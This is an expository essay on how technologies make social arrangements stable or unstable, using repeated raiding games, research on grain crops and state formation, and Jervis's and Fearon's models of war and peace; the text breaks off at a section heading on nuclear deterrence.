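# Technological equilibria: how to work out which social arrangements a technology supports and which it rules out

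## What it means for a technology to support or exclude a social arrangement

Technological equilibria are the social arrangements that can last under a given technology. A social arrangement here means a lasting pattern of who rules, owns, works, fights and cooperates, such as mass democracy, serfdom or an armed peace between states. A technology changes what people can gain from attacking, ruling, taxing, cheating or cooperating with one another, so arrangements that used to last may break down and new ones may become possible.

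The phrase "technological equilibria" has no standard definition and isn't the name of a field. Economists, political scientists, historians and scholars of international relations each study parts of the subject in their own terms. The closest existing phrase is probably "realpolitik equilibrium", from Ribbonfarm's *Realtechnik, Nausea and Technological Longing* (2012), a blog essay on technology and power. The phrase means a political settlement that everyone with the power to disrupt it recognises. It would be close to the idea game theorists use if it meant a settlement that no one with that power has a reason to break.

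### Why a lasting institution can be an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor can gain by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. A social arrangement is viable under a technology if it is an equilibrium under that technology. Otherwise the technology excludes it, because someone would gain by breaking it. A viable arrangement can still be bad. Serfdom can be an equilibrium, and so can a feud that both families want to end but neither can end alone.

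Whether a technology supports an arrangement depends on who counts as an actor. An actor can be a person, a firm, an army or a state, provided that it can act as a unit. A thousand peasants might all gain by revolting together even though each would lose by revolting alone. While they can't coordinate, the lord's rule passes the test. If they get an easy way to time an uprising, the village becomes an actor and can revolt as a group, which no single peasant could do.

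Institutions fit the definition less obviously, because they look like rules rather than anyone's choices. Consider a president whose term has run out and who would like to stay. The constitution requires him to leave, but he does so because he expects soldiers and officials to ignore his orders if he stays. Each soldier would ignore them because he expects his comrades to do the same, and nobody wants to be the only one who backed a failed coup. The rule holds because the people who could break it, including those whose job is to enforce it, would not gain by doing so. If soldiers instead expected their comrades to obey the president, the constitution would no longer constrain him, even with its text unchanged.

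Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, read treaties in the same way. They argue that negotiators explore the choices open to each side and, if they succeed, discover an equilibrium that the situation already contained. Where no equilibrium exists, no agreement endures. This slightly understates what diplomats can do, since a treaty can also set up inspections and penalties that change the incentives to cheat. But enforcement must also be part of an equilibrium, so someone has to find it worthwhile to inspect and punish.

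### Two neighbours and a faster boat

Suppose two neighbours meet every season, and each time they meet, each chooses whether to keep the peace or raid. The table gives one neighbour's payoffs, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | The other keeps the peace | The other raids |
|---|---|---|
| **He keeps the peace** | 6 | 0 |
| **He raids** | 8 | 2 |

If the two neighbours met only once, peace could not hold. A raid brings 8 instead of 6 against a peaceful neighbour, and 2 instead of 0 against a raider. Each does better by raiding whatever the other does, so both raid and get 2, though both could have had 6 by keeping the peace.

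Repeated meetings change the calculation, because a man who raids today may lose the peace tomorrow. Suppose that one raid ends the peace for good. Let *w* be the weight that each neighbour gives the next season relative to the present one, so that *w* is 0 if only the present counts and 1 if both count equally. The weight is lower if the neighbours are impatient, or if they might not meet again because one of them may die or move away.

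Peace for ever is worth 6 + 6*w* + 6*w*² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − *w*). A raid brings 8 now and then 2 in every later season, or 8 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*) in all. Peace holds if

6/(1 − *w*) ≥ 8 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 6 ≥ 8 − 6*w*, so *w* ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 2) ≈ 0.33. The numerator is how much more a surprise raid yields than a peaceful season, and the denominator is how much more it yields than a season of the endless raiding that follows.

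Suppose a better raiding technology, such as a faster boat, lets a lone raider carry off 11 instead of 8, and nothing else changes. The threshold rises to (11 − 6)/(11 − 2) = 5/9, or about 0.56. For neighbours whose weight is 0.5, lasting peace is still worth 12, but breaking it is now worth 13 instead of 10. The fast boat therefore excludes peace, which was viable before, even though neither neighbour has become greedier or more short-sighted and both would be better off without the boat. Mutual raiding is an equilibrium with either boat, because a man who stops raiding on his own gets 0 instead of 2 regardless of the boats' speed.

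No other threat could keep the peace in this game. Each neighbour can secure at least 2 a season by raiding, whatever the other does, so no punishment is harsher than raiding for ever, and at a weight of 0.5 even that fails to deter a raid. Milder punishments deter less. If a raid brought only one season of retaliation, peace would have needed a weight of 0.5 with the slow boat, and no weight up to 1 would be enough with the fast boat. In general, to show that a technology excludes an arrangement, one has to consider the strongest response that people could credibly make to a breach, because the failure of a weaker response shows only that one way of keeping the arrangement going does not work.

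The end of peace does not determine what replaces it. With the fast boat and a weight of 0.5, the neighbours could take turns raiding unopposed, one this season and the other the next, agreeing that any breach means raiding for ever. This arrangement passes the test because the one who submits first can expect about 7.3 over time, against 4 from fighting every season, so he has no reason to resist.

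The game also counts against the claim in Ribbonfarm's essay that only technological change disrupts realpolitik equilibria. A run of bad harvests could leave both neighbours so desperate for food now that the weight they gave the future fell below 0.33. The peace would then collapse even though they still had the old, slow boats.

### Three effects of a new technology

The fast boat destroyed an old arrangement. A technology can also make a new arrangement viable, or change which arrangement people are likely to reach without changing which ones are viable. Discussions of technology and society often fail to distinguish these three effects, which require different evidence.

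Better ploughs can make peace viable for the warring neighbours who have fast boats and a weight of 0.5. If the ploughs raise the value of a peaceful season from 6 to 9 and a raider still takes 11, the threshold for peace falls to 2/9, or 0.22, which is below their weight. Richer farms probably mean richer loot, but even if the raider's take also rises by 3, to 14, the threshold is 5/12, or 0.42, and peace is still viable. The neighbours may keep raiding anyway, because mutual raiding is still an equilibrium and neither gains by stopping alone. An arrangement is viable if it would last once people reached it, whether or not they ever do.

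A technology can also affect which equilibrium people are likely to reach. Suppose two neighbours have no history together and a weight of 0.6, high enough for peace to be viable with either boat. Each has to guess whether the other will raid from the start or keep the peace until someone raids him. With the slow boat, a man who opens peacefully gets 15 over time from a peaceful neighbour and 3 from a raider, while a man who raids from the start gets 11 and 5. Opening peacefully is therefore the better choice if he thinks the chance of a peaceful neighbour is at least one in three. The fast boat raises the 11 to 14, which raises the chance he needs to two in three. Peace and mutual raiding are equilibria with either boat, but strangers with fast boats need far more trust to end up at peace.

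In his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published in *Modern Technology*, a 1980 special issue of *Daedalus*, the political theorist Langdon Winner collected industrial cases of technologies that support or exclude social arrangements. He reports the business historian Alfred Chandler's argument that railways needed a new form of organisation, a large administrative hierarchy, to run safely and on time, and that small family firms could not do the job in most cases.

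California's tomato fields look more like a case of a technology destroying an old arrangement. The mechanical harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. Other things also changed in those years, so the decline can't be attributed to the machine from these figures alone. But a small farm with hand pickers would lose out, because it couldn't match the harvester's lower cost per ton and grew too few tomatoes to spread the price of a machine over.

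Winner's strangest case is Cyrus McCormick's reaper works in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, while McCormick's son, Cyrus II, was fighting the union of skilled iron moulders, the company spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines. Unskilled men could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more to make. The company gave the machines up after three years, but by then the union was gone. If that account is right (Winner takes it from the historian Robert Ozanne), the machines helped the company get rid of the union but had no lasting effect on which social arrangements were viable at the works.

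People may also never settle into a stable arrangement. Kusnezov and Jones draw on a model in which many players learn from experience. It has two parameters: α, the rate at which players forget past results, and β, how strongly they favour whatever has worked best so far. With *p* players, behaviour settles down when α/β is above about √*p* and wanders chaotically when it is below, so each extra player makes settling harder. This was a smaller worry with nuclear weapons, which only a handful of states had, than it is with cyber weapons, which anyone with a laptop might use. Kusnezov and Jones place cyber weapons deep in the chaotic region, based on their judgement, rather than a measurement, that attackers are numerous, remember what worked and repeat it. They go too far in suggesting that such games may have no Nash equilibrium, since Nash proved that every game with finitely many players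 and choices has at least one, provided that the players may choose at random. It is safer to say that an equilibrium exists but the players never find it.

### Stronger and weaker claims

In *The Poverty of Philosophy*, a polemic against the French socialist Proudhon, Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". This is the most famous claim about technology and social order, and among the strongest. Read literally, it means that each technology has exactly one viable arrangement. Marx reasoned that new productive forces change how people produce, which changes how they earn a living and, with that, all their social relations. Later in the same chapter he made a more modest claim, that an oppressed class can free itself only once the existing productive powers and social relations can no longer exist side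 by side. This second claim is about exclusion, and it is much easier to defend because it requires the old order to fail but leaves open what replaces it.

The economist Robert Heilbroner split the mill remark into two questions 120 years later, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967): whether technology advances in a fixed sequence, and whether a given technology imposes a given society. He answered the first with a cautious yes. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, big leaps are rare, and each stage needs the skills of the one before. For example, James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder, and nobody could have built steam engines in large numbers until a metalworking industry existed, whatever they knew about steam.

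Heilbroner's answer to the other question, whether machines shape society, was more divided. Steam-powered production does shape society to the extent that it needs workers who come to the factory and keep its hours, and people to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. In equilibrium terms, factory technology excluded production by craftsmen who work at home when they like, but it was compatible with at least two political orders. Knowing the machinery, one could have predicted what those orders had in common, namely managers and timetables.

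The Soviet case became harder to interpret after the collapse in 1991. One could argue that industrial technology, or the electronics that followed it, had excluded central planning all along and that the system took seventy years to fail. One could also blame the collapse on political choices that had little to do with technology. An arrangement can exist for a time without being viable, and it can end for reasons other than technology. A claim that a technology supports or excludes an arrangement therefore needs to specify a time scale, which many writers omit.

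Heilbroner also pointed out that societies choose which technologies to develop, which complicates every argument from technology to society. Interchangeable parts failed to spread in France and England, where government and market interest was too weak, but succeeded in America, where labour was expensive and there were no guilds. The presence of slaves generally discouraged the use of machines. He therefore settled for what he called, after William James, "soft determinism", in which technology strongly influences society but is also influenced by it. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays on the question, most historians are further still from Marx. Those who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally treat them as social products, open to democratic control. These views are compatible with an equilibrium analysis,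 because the fast boat changes what the neighbours do regardless of who built it or why, but the analyst must remember that the technology is held fixed only for the purpose of the test.

The medieval historian Lynn White took the weak position, writing that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". *The Great Stirrup Controversy* recounts that he nevertheless made a strong claim for the stirrup as the origin of feudalism. *Kranzberg's Six Laws of Technology, a Metaphor, and a Story*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing, calls the open-door view "technological voluntarism" and describes it as attractive but incomplete. The raiding game shows one reason it is incomplete. White's image fits a technology that affects only its user, but when one neighbour takes up the fast boat, the other faces raids whether or not he buys one too, so he can't keep his old situation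 by refusing the boat.

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) takes a voluntarist view of AI, treating technological and sociopolitical choices as independent. It correctly observes that nothing in the technology requires companies to retrain models constantly at the largest possible scale, and that they do so because of market incentives. But a company that stopped retraining while its competitors continued might lose its customers. If so, constant retraining is an equilibrium among the companies. As with the neighbours in the raiding game, they could change the pattern collectively, but none of them could change it alone.

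In his essay, Winner distinguishes the claim that a technology *requires* certain social conditions, and could not operate without them, from the weaker claim that it is *strongly compatible* with them. He illustrates the first with nuclear power. He quotes one writer who held that accepting nuclear plants means accepting a techno-scientific, industrial and military elite to run them, and another, the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. He illustrates the second with solar energy, whose advocates argued that small, scattered installations suit local and democratic control but did not claim that solar energy requires it.

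In equilibrium terms, saying that a technology "requires" a social arrangement means that it excludes every alternative, while "compatible with" means only that the arrangement is viable, perhaps easier to sustain than before. Claims that a technology requires an arrangement are therefore easier to refute, because one lasting counterexample is enough. France, which has drawn most of its electricity from reactors for decades and has remained a democracy, refutes the claim that nuclear power requires authoritarian rule. The claim that solar power is compatible with decentralized control is consistent with almost any evidence, even a desert full of panels owned by a single utility, so it is little help in predicting what will happen.

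Winner also asks whether the social conditions lie inside the technical system or in the society around it. He argues that the atom bomb can be kept safe only by a rigid, centralised chain of command. This applies inside the organisation that controls the bomb, but the society around it can vary, since both democracies and dictatorships have held nuclear weapons. Winner leaves open whether large industry also requires hierarchy. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships impose strict authority on workers no matter who owns them, and Chandler's evidence points the same way. But worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and team assembly in Swedish car factories suggested to some people that hierarchy was habitual rather than necessary.

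Winner uses his best-known story to make a different point, about design. Citing Robert Caro's biography, he says the New York builder Robert Moses made the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away from places such as Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the parkways' rules barred buses anyway. Even if the story is true, the exclusion came from how Moses designed those particular bridges, since bridges in general exclude nobody.

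An arrangement that fails the test may still last for some time. The Intelligence Curse, an essay on AI and political power, concedes that culture, government and institutions have great inertia, so an incentive to move in some direction does not guarantee the move. It still holds that incentives have the deepest influence on social structures in the long run, and cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that structures and values shifted with each great change in how societies got their energy and food. Both points can be right, because an excluded arrangement is one that somebody gains by breaking, and how soon that happens depends on who notices the opportunity, who is willing to take the risk and who copies them.

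### The order of the analysis

The first step is to work out which gains and losses the technology changes, and for whom. The second is to apply the stability test to rivals who may attack each other, then to rulers and the people they rule, and then to the parties to an agreement. If several arrangements pass, the next step is to ask which will prevail and for how long. Competition between societies matters a great deal here, as in the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of technological determinism. The reasoning can then be checked against history, including the record of past forecasts. It is worth applying the same steps to advanced AI only after that check. Advanced AI here means AI that could do most of the cognitive work people are now paid to do, and do it more cheaply.

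## Describing the technology: the features that change what people can do to one another

The first step is to replace the technology's name with a list of its structural features, the properties that change what people can gain or lose in dealing with one another. In the raiding game, a sack big enough to let a raider carry off as much as the fast boat did would also have ended the peace, while a new kind of hull that left the loot the same would have changed nothing. A name like "agriculture" hides such differences because it covers both wheat and cassava, and wheat is far easier to tax.

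There is no agreed list of features, but these seven cover most arguments about technology and power.

| Feature | Definition | Question that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful scale and cost of entry | The least of it worth having, and the price of that much | Who could afford one that works? | A household can use one solar panel, but a nuclear power station costs billions |
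| Cost of copying | What the next user pays once someone already has it | What would a rival have to spend to catch up? | A copy of a program costs almost nothing, while a second warship costs nearly as much as the first |
| Appropriability | How easily someone other than the producer can find and seize the product | If armed strangers came, how much could they carry off? | Grain in a barn, compared with potatoes still in the ground |
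| Visibility of use | How easily outsiders can tell who is using it, and how much | What would an inspector see? | Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a germ-weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant |
| Help to attackers or defenders | Whether it makes taking and destroying cheaper, or protecting | If both sides had it, which would gain? | Siege cannon helped attackers against medieval walls |
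| Replacement of human labour or dependence on it | How many people must cooperate for it to work | What happens if they refuse? | A war galley went nowhere without its rowers, while a motor launch needs two or three crew |
| Speed of effect | The time between the decision to use it and the result | Can anyone respond before it is over? | A long-range missile arrives in about half an hour, while a siege could last months |

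The analyst needs to find the feature that would change someone's choice and distinguish it from features that often accompany it. This doesn't require a figure for every row. For example, visibility and appropriability usually go together, because people can't seize what they can't find. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman's *Transparency, Appropriability and the Early State* even argues that the transparency of production determines what a state can extract. But either feature can occur without the other, as with a dam, which is easy to see but impossible to carry off, or a diamond, which is easy to carry off but hard to see.

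### Why grain can pay for a state

A field of wheat or barley ripens all at once, so the farmer has to store the harvest to feed his family for the rest of the year. The stored grain keeps well, holds a lot of energy for its weight and sits where a tax collector can find it. Many roots and tubers lack these properties. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, and it rots soon after digging. Roots are also about 70 percent water, which makes them heavy to haul to a distant capital. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that this difference in how easily a crop can be taxed or seized explains why states arose in some farming regions and not in others.

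Suppose a village harvests 100 units of food. If the crop is grain, a tax collector takes 30 units, uses 5 in collecting them, and nets 25. If the crop is roots, he uses 10 units on searching and digging, finds only 5, and so loses 5. Only grain can support a state here. If he still uses the same amount of food and takes the same share of each crop, a poor grain harvest of 50 nets him 10, while a rich root harvest of 200 only lets him break even. A bigger harvest helps him, but much less than a switch from roots to grain.

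Farmers can also choose which crop to plant. A farmer who grows 100 units of grain keeps 70 after tax, so if his land would yield more than 70 units of roots, which go untaxed, he does better to plant those. The state therefore needs grain to outyield roots by more than the tax. Mayshar and colleagues reach the same condition in a formal model, in which the ruler also has to cover the fixed cost of keeping away bandits, who are attracted to stored grain just as tax collectors are. In the model, even a purely selfish ruler leaves farmers better off than they would be under anarchy, partly because he can commit to taking a smaller share.

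European villagers seem to have made this choice during the Dutch wars of 1557–1609. According to the historian William McNeill, whom Mayshar and colleagues quote, people along the Spanish army's route learned to leave their potatoes in the ground and dig up only what they needed, because foraging soldiers would not dig while there was grain in the barns.

Appropriability also depends on what the neighbours grow. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) suggests, as one reading of its results, that taxing adjoining fields with different crop cycles took a prolonged effort that was often beyond an early state. In the invented village, if the grain came in at six different times and each trip cost 5, the trips would use up the whole 30.

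Mayshar and colleagues want to replace an explanation that goes back to Adam Smith, in which farming produced more food than farmers needed and the surplus fed rulers, soldiers and scribes. They object that extra food normally led to extra people, who ate it, as had presumably happened whenever hunters improved their methods. On their account, taxation created the surplus. If a ruler seizes part of the harvest from farmers who have nothing to spare, their numbers fall, and each remaining farmer gets more out of the land. The population settles at a level where farmers grow more than they eat, and the ruler takes the difference.

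### Testing appropriability against productivity

If fertile land leads to states, it should do so whatever crop grows on it. But if states depend on how easily a crop can be appropriated, fertile land under root crops should have few of them, and fertility should help little in predicting states once we know the crop. New Guinea is a good test because its new crop came from outside. The sweet potato arrived in the 17th century and raised output, population and the number of pigs slaughtered at feasts, yet the highlands remained divided among warring tribes. The Bushong of the Congo adopted maize in the same century and became a kingdom, while the Lele across the river avoided cereals and hierarchy. That comparison is weaker evidence because a Bushong leader promoted the maize, so the political change may have come before the crop.

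Mayshar and colleagues began their statistical work with the Ethnographic Atlas, the anthropologist George Murdock's database of 1,267 societies, most of them observed in the 19th and early 20th centuries. It grades political hierarchy from 1 (no authority above the local community) to 5 (a large state). Societies that lived mainly on cereals scored 0.70 points higher than the rest. That difference alone is weak evidence that growing cereals led to hierarchy, since rulers might have made their subjects grow grain.

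To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the supposed cause but should affect the outcome in no other way. Theirs was how many more calories a piece of land could yield under cereals than under roots. They calculated this from estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of what the climate, which rulers can't change, allows without irrigation. An increase of one standard deviation in this advantage made a society about 20 percentage points more likely to live on cereals. Using only the differences in crops that the instrument predicts, they estimated that cereals raised the hierarchy score by 1.17, slightly more than the step from a large chiefdom to a state. When they added land productivity and allowed for differences between continents, the cereal effect was 1.06 and the productivity effect was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable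 from zero. The cereal result also held when they controlled for the potential for irrigation, a test prompted by the historian Karl Wittfogel's claim that despotism originated in irrigation.

The Atlas describes societies thousands of years after farming began, so they also looked further back. For AD 450, they checked which crops had wild relatives that people could have domesticated in the territories of 159 modern countries. Territories with such relatives of cereals but not of roots scored 0.50 higher than territories with neither, on an index from 0 to 1 whose average was 0.38. Territories with both showed no such effect. This is hard to explain with the surplus theory, since a wider choice of crops should mean more food, but we would expect it if farmers preferred crops that nobody could take from them.

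Another test used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. Across 151 countries between 1000 and 1950, an increase of one standard deviation in the cereal advantage raised the hierarchy index by 0.19, while land productivity had no significant effect. Before 1500, the trend in hierarchy was no different in the countries that would later gain most. However, the timing fits the explanation poorly, because most of the change in hierarchy came in the 16th century, while Mayshar and colleagues date the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa to the 17th. Colonisation also happened in this period, and excluding colonies reduced the estimate by about a third.

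The main published criticism concerns the Atlas. In a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original figures almost exactly and then varied the method. The original cereal effect was only borderline significant when the calculation included land productivity (p = 0.056). When they capped the most extreme 3 percent of values for the cereal advantage, the effect fell from 1.06 to 0.63 and was no longer significant. With controls for climate type it fell to 0.42, and in one version it disappeared while land productivity showed a weak positive effect.

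Some of these failures are worse for the theory than others. When Cook and colleagues kept only societies that grew cereals or roots, the estimate rose, from 0.89 to 1.28 in the version that compares societies within continents, but it became so imprecise that it could have been zero. A smaller sample would reduce precision even if the theory were right. The climate result is harder to dismiss. Land that favours cereals over roots is mostly good land (the two measures have a correlation of nearly 0.8), so the Atlas data can do little to separate their effects. There is also measurement error in the yield estimates, which mattered when Araujo and Possebom re-evaluated three influential studies that used the FAO data, in *Potato Potahto in the FAO-GAEZ Productivity Measures*. The sizes of the effects therefore deserve less trust than their direction. The results from wild relatives don't depend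 on those estimates, and Cook and colleagues did not test them.

Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, used a different method on much the same ethnographic data. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how often each trait appeared or vanished along its branches. Societies with grain became states at a low rate, and those without it at a rate of about zero. Intensive farming, which the surplus theory treats as a cause of states, looked more like a result of them. It doubled the rate at which states appeared, but having a state multiplied the rate of adopting intensive farming by six.

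They also found exceptions. In 14 of the 90 states in this sample, the main crop was something other than grain, although the political scientist James Scott had written that history records no cassava, yam or sweet potato states. Most of the 14 were small states in tropical Africa, and within the large Atlantic–Congo language family there was no link between grain and statehood. Mayshar and colleagues dispute the Atlas's classification of the three root-growing societies it lists as large states, and they set aside states such as Venice and several African kingdoms that lived mainly by taxing trade. This suggests a weaker claim than Scott's. States can form where people grow root crops, but their rulers lose one source of revenue and need another, such as taxes on trade.

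Taxation is a less certain explanation for the link between grain and states. Opie and Atkinson found that taxes tended to appear in grain-growing societies, but they had tax data for only 83 societies. Grain is also easy to transport, so it could have encouraged trade and a demand for someone to police that trade. Large communal grain stores may have needed managers. If raiding was the main problem, the outcome would depend on a second feature, whether weapons favour attackers or defenders. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) summarises the political scientist Carles Boix's argument that weapons favouring looters, such as horses, tend to produce monarchies. Boix expects republics where the farmers won instead, although both kinds of state would have relied on grain.

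### Two common errors

A common error is to treat a family of designs as a single technology when its members differ in the decisive feature. Root crops, for example, differ in how easily they can be taxed or stolen. The Incas freeze-dried potatoes into chuño, which keeps, and *Barter and Hierarchy* (2025) lists it with maize and quinoa among the staples in the state's storehouses. For a tax collector, chuño has more in common with grain than with a fresh potato. Cassava varieties differ too. Because thieves prefer sweet cassava, women in Malawi, especially single women, often plant bitter, toxic varieties that take much more work to make edible. Mayshar and colleagues accept that counting only cereals as appropriable is too simple.

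"Foraging" is too broad as well. Some native Californians avoided relying on dried salmon for centuries, apparently because a cache of fish takes a lot of work to build up and is easy to rob. Once they relied on it, they settled in permanent villages and their societies became more complex, though they had planted nothing. Nuclear reactors also differ in how easily inspectors can notice refuelling, since some designs have to shut down for it and others take new fuel while they run. The remedy is to divide each category until the members of each group share the same decisive feature, even if that separates technologies that share a name or groups dried potatoes with wheat.

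The other error is to take early, costly versions as typical. In 1960 computers filled rooms, and only governments, universities and large firms could afford them. Someone who wrote "high cost of entry" in the first row of the table would have been right about those machines but badly wrong about what computers would do to society. Sequencing the first human genome took an international project and roughly three billion dollars, but a laboratory can now sequence one for less than a thousand. Costs can also rise as a technology matures. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane in a bicycle shop, while only a few countries today can build an advanced fighter.

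How long a technology stays expensive depends partly on what the money pays for. The first builder bears most of the cost of trial and error, because later builders can copy the answer. A high price that mainly covers research is therefore little guide to who will have the technology in twenty years. A price that mainly covers scarce materials, energy or large plant is likely to fall more slowly. Arguments from high cost, such as George Orwell's claim that expensive weapons favour despotism, hold only while the cost stays high.

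## Whether rivals attack or keep the peace

An armed peace is viable if no rival gains by attacking while the others hold back. The neighbours in the raiding game could deter raids because a victim could raid back the next season. An attack that destroys the victim's ability to retaliate removes that deterrent, and peace then depends on what each side expects to gain from a single attack. The two most important features are whether the weapon helps attackers or defenders and how quickly it takes effect.

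### Jervis's two questions

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that only want to keep what they have still arm against one another and sometimes fight. His answer starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies. Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on two questions.

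Whether rivals attack depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The advantage depends partly on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset a dollar its rival spends on attack. This ratio also affects arms races. Suppose one state adds 100 units of weapons and its rival needs only 50 to feel as safe as before. The first state then needs 25 to offset those 50, its rival needs 12.5, and the additions keep shrinking towards a total of 200. If it took 120 units to offset every 100, each addition would be bigger than the last.

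The advantage also depends on timing, because a state may do better with its existing forces by striking first than by waiting. If so, a state that expects war in a crisis has a reason to start it, even if it would prefer peace.

Jervis also asks whether outsiders can tell a force built for defence from one built for attack. In practice this is often hard. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". When outsiders can tell the difference, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor's preparations give warning, and everyone can agree to ban the weapons that only an attacker needs.

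How much a weapon threatens a rival also depends on geography. The British foreign secretary Edward Grey told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The Germans pointed out that their trade and colonies were vulnerable to the British navy. Governments can sometimes agree to limits that leave their forces able to defend but harder to use for attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and the American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without fortified bases to attack Japan.

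The two questions give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may have to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close, as its leaders saw it. | States alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe. Jervis thought most periods of history were like this. |
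| **Attacking and defending forces look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay. Jervis's nuclear example is a world of missile submarines that the enemy can hunt down. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no use for attacking weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. An example is a world of missile submarines that nobody can find. |

Europe before 1914 belongs in one of these boxes if judged by its leaders' beliefs and in another if judged by its actual technology. The leaders remembered Bismarck's short, easy victories and expected another like them, so they sought permanent allies, spent heavily and planned to mobilise first. But trenches and machine guns actually gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis puts the real technology of the time in the doubly stable world, and thinks that leaders who understood it would have rushed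 for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. After the war, Britain and France expected defence to go on dominating and armed more slowly. Hitler wanted to redraw borders, so he had good reason to look for a way to overcome trench defences, and the German army found one in 1940 using tanks. A stability test therefore has to use what the rivals believe about their weapons, even though those beliefs may stay wrong until a war is fought.

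### When no division of the prize can hold

Jervis's worlds give tendencies but no threshold at which peace fails. Fearon (1995) derived one in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He started from the observation that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they could not agree on that settlement beforehand, not just that each hoped to win.

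Part of his explanation is that rivals may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting every day doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

Suppose that states A and B both want a province worth 1. In peace, A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. If A strikes first, it wins the whole province with probability *p*₁. If B strikes first, A wins with a lower probability, *p*₂. The losses from fighting are *cA* for A and *cB* for B, measured as shares of the province's value.

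A can expect *p*₁ − *cA* from striking first, so it will keep the peace only if *x* ≥ *p*₁ − *cA*. B wins with probability 1 − *p*₂ if it strikes first, so it needs 1 − *x* ≥ 1 − *p*₂ − *cB*, which is the same as *x* ≤ *p*₂ + *cB*. Some value of *x* satisfies both only if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *cA* + *cB*.

The left side is how much a state improves its chance of winning by striking first instead of second. The right side is the total harm the war would do to both states.

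If *p*₁ is 0.7, *p*₂ is 0.3 and war costs each side 0.15, then A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.55 of the province. B needs the same share, and they can't both have it, so these weapons rule out peace. If war costs each side 0.25, each needs only 0.45, and any division from 45–55 to 55–45 will hold.

In the case with low costs, both states would still prefer an even split to war. If both mobilised at the same time and had equal chances, each would expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, which is less than half the province. But neither can rely on the split, because the other could accept it and then attack, expecting 0.55.

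People use "offensive advantage" for several different things, but Fearon found that only one of them, better odds for whoever attacks, can rule out peace in this way. Suppose instead that attacking costs less than defending, and A's odds are even whoever starts the war. The left side of the condition is then zero, so the condition for peace always holds. Cutting the attacker's cost from 0.25 to 0.05 narrows the range of shares that A and B will both accept from 0.25–0.75 to 0.45–0.55, but never eliminates it.

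Weapons may also make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. This might discourage war, since leaders who care most about survival would be more afraid to risk it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) develops this argument against the usual view that an advantage for attackers leads to war.

Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often excludes peace entirely. Even in July 1914, when many leaders held extreme views about the value of moving first, they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. They had been living in peace with the same weapons. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had a political reason to wait, because he wanted Russia to look like the aggressor so that Britain might stay neutral. In the model, losing British neutrality would count as part of *cA*.

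Fearon thought the advantage of striking first more often makes other causes of war worse. If war costs each side 0.25 and the odds are even whoever attacks first, the range of divisions both sides would accept is 0.5 wide. If the side that attacks first has a 0.7 chance of winning and the other side 0.3, the range is only 0.1 wide, so a much smaller mistake about the other side's strength or determination can lead to war.

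The Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, shows how such a mistake can persist. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certain" means 0.9, the two estimates add up to 1.4, and no division could satisfy both countries unless their combined losses from fighting came to at least 0.4 of the value of what they were disputing. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't easily correct the Russians. The Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it. A first-strike advantage can therefore leave fewer settlements that both sides would accept and also give each side a reason to hide information the other needs to find one.

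### Why nuclear peace depends on weapons that survive

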